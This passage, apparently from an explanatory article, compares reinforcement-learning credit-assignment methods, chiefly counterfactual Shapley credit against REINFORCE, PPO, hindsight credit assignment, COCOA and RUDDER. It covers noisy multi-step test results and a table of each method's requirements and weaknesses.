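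On the luck branch, the last act gets zero credit if the coin has already landed, because replacing it cannot change the reward. The plain advantage also gives it zero, so this part of the test does not favour Shapley credit over an exact advantage. The first act gets +0.25 if the coin brings a reward and −0.25 if it doesn't, which averages to zero. A single lucky win can therefore earn the first act more credit than a skilful one.

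For the training test, Li and colleagues lengthened the problem to 100 steps, with two possible acts at each, and put the coin's reward near the start. They ran each method 50 times, with up to 3,000 episodes per run. Without added noise, several older methods did at least as well as Shapley credit. When they added random noise with a standard deviation of 3 to every reward, Shapley credit succeeded most often, while REINFORCE and PPO failed. Hindsight credit assignment failed even without noise, because both branches ended in the same observation.

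Another test more closely resembles the problem of useless threats. Only the first of 100 acts affected the final reward, and every reward included noise with a standard deviation of 10. Shapley credit identified the right first act in all runs, REINFORCE in about 58% and PPO in about 5%. Li and colleagues describe REINFORCE as drifting at random and succeeding roughly half the time, much as chance alone decides which habit forms in the basic contest.

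In a third test, the agent had to make up to 25 correct choices in a row while resisting smaller immediate rewards. Every run began with one successful attempt stored in memory. Only Shapley credit, combined with frequent replay of the acts that had mattered most, still worked on chains longer than ten, and even its performance fell as the chains grew. Every correct act mattered in this task, so it tested whether the agent could learn from delayed reward, not whether it could identify useless acts.

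These environments are very small. The largest that Li and colleagues describe is a grid puzzle with 400 possible situations, where they calculated credit along a single 13-step solution without training an agent. They have not yet tested the method on Atari games or simulated robots. The method also needs a simulator that can return to earlier situations. One replay per episode doubles the number of simulated steps, and the task with the chains of choices used 16 replays per episode. On that task, the method needed fewer episodes than the other methods but did not reduce total simulation.

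### What each method needs

| Method | What it needs | Credit for a useless threat in the basic contest | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight credit assignment | Probability of each act given the outcome | Zero in every game | A hidden factor behind both act and win |
| COCOA | Effect of each act on the chance of the rewarding event | Zero in every game | The same |
| Later-information baseline | Facts that predict the result and are independent of the act | Zero on average, variance 0.15 | Facts that the act influenced |
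| Imagined alternatives | A model of the same game with another act | Zero in every game if it holds all luck fixed | Model errors and lasting hidden factors |
| RUDDER | A prediction of the return after each step | Zero in every game | Luck that comes to light during the act |
| Counterfactual Shapley credit | A simulator that can be reset | Zero on average, variance 0.15 with one replay | Cost, and fresh luck after a change |

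The entries for credit assume exact estimates or an accurate simulator. Only Shapley credit tries a different act in the environment itself; the other methods must infer the effect of waiting from games already played. Shapley credit can therefore reveal the sighted player's useless threats even to a learner that cannot see strength, as long as the simulator restores the same rival. A designer who has recordings but no simulator may benefit most from recording what the player could see when it decided to threaten.
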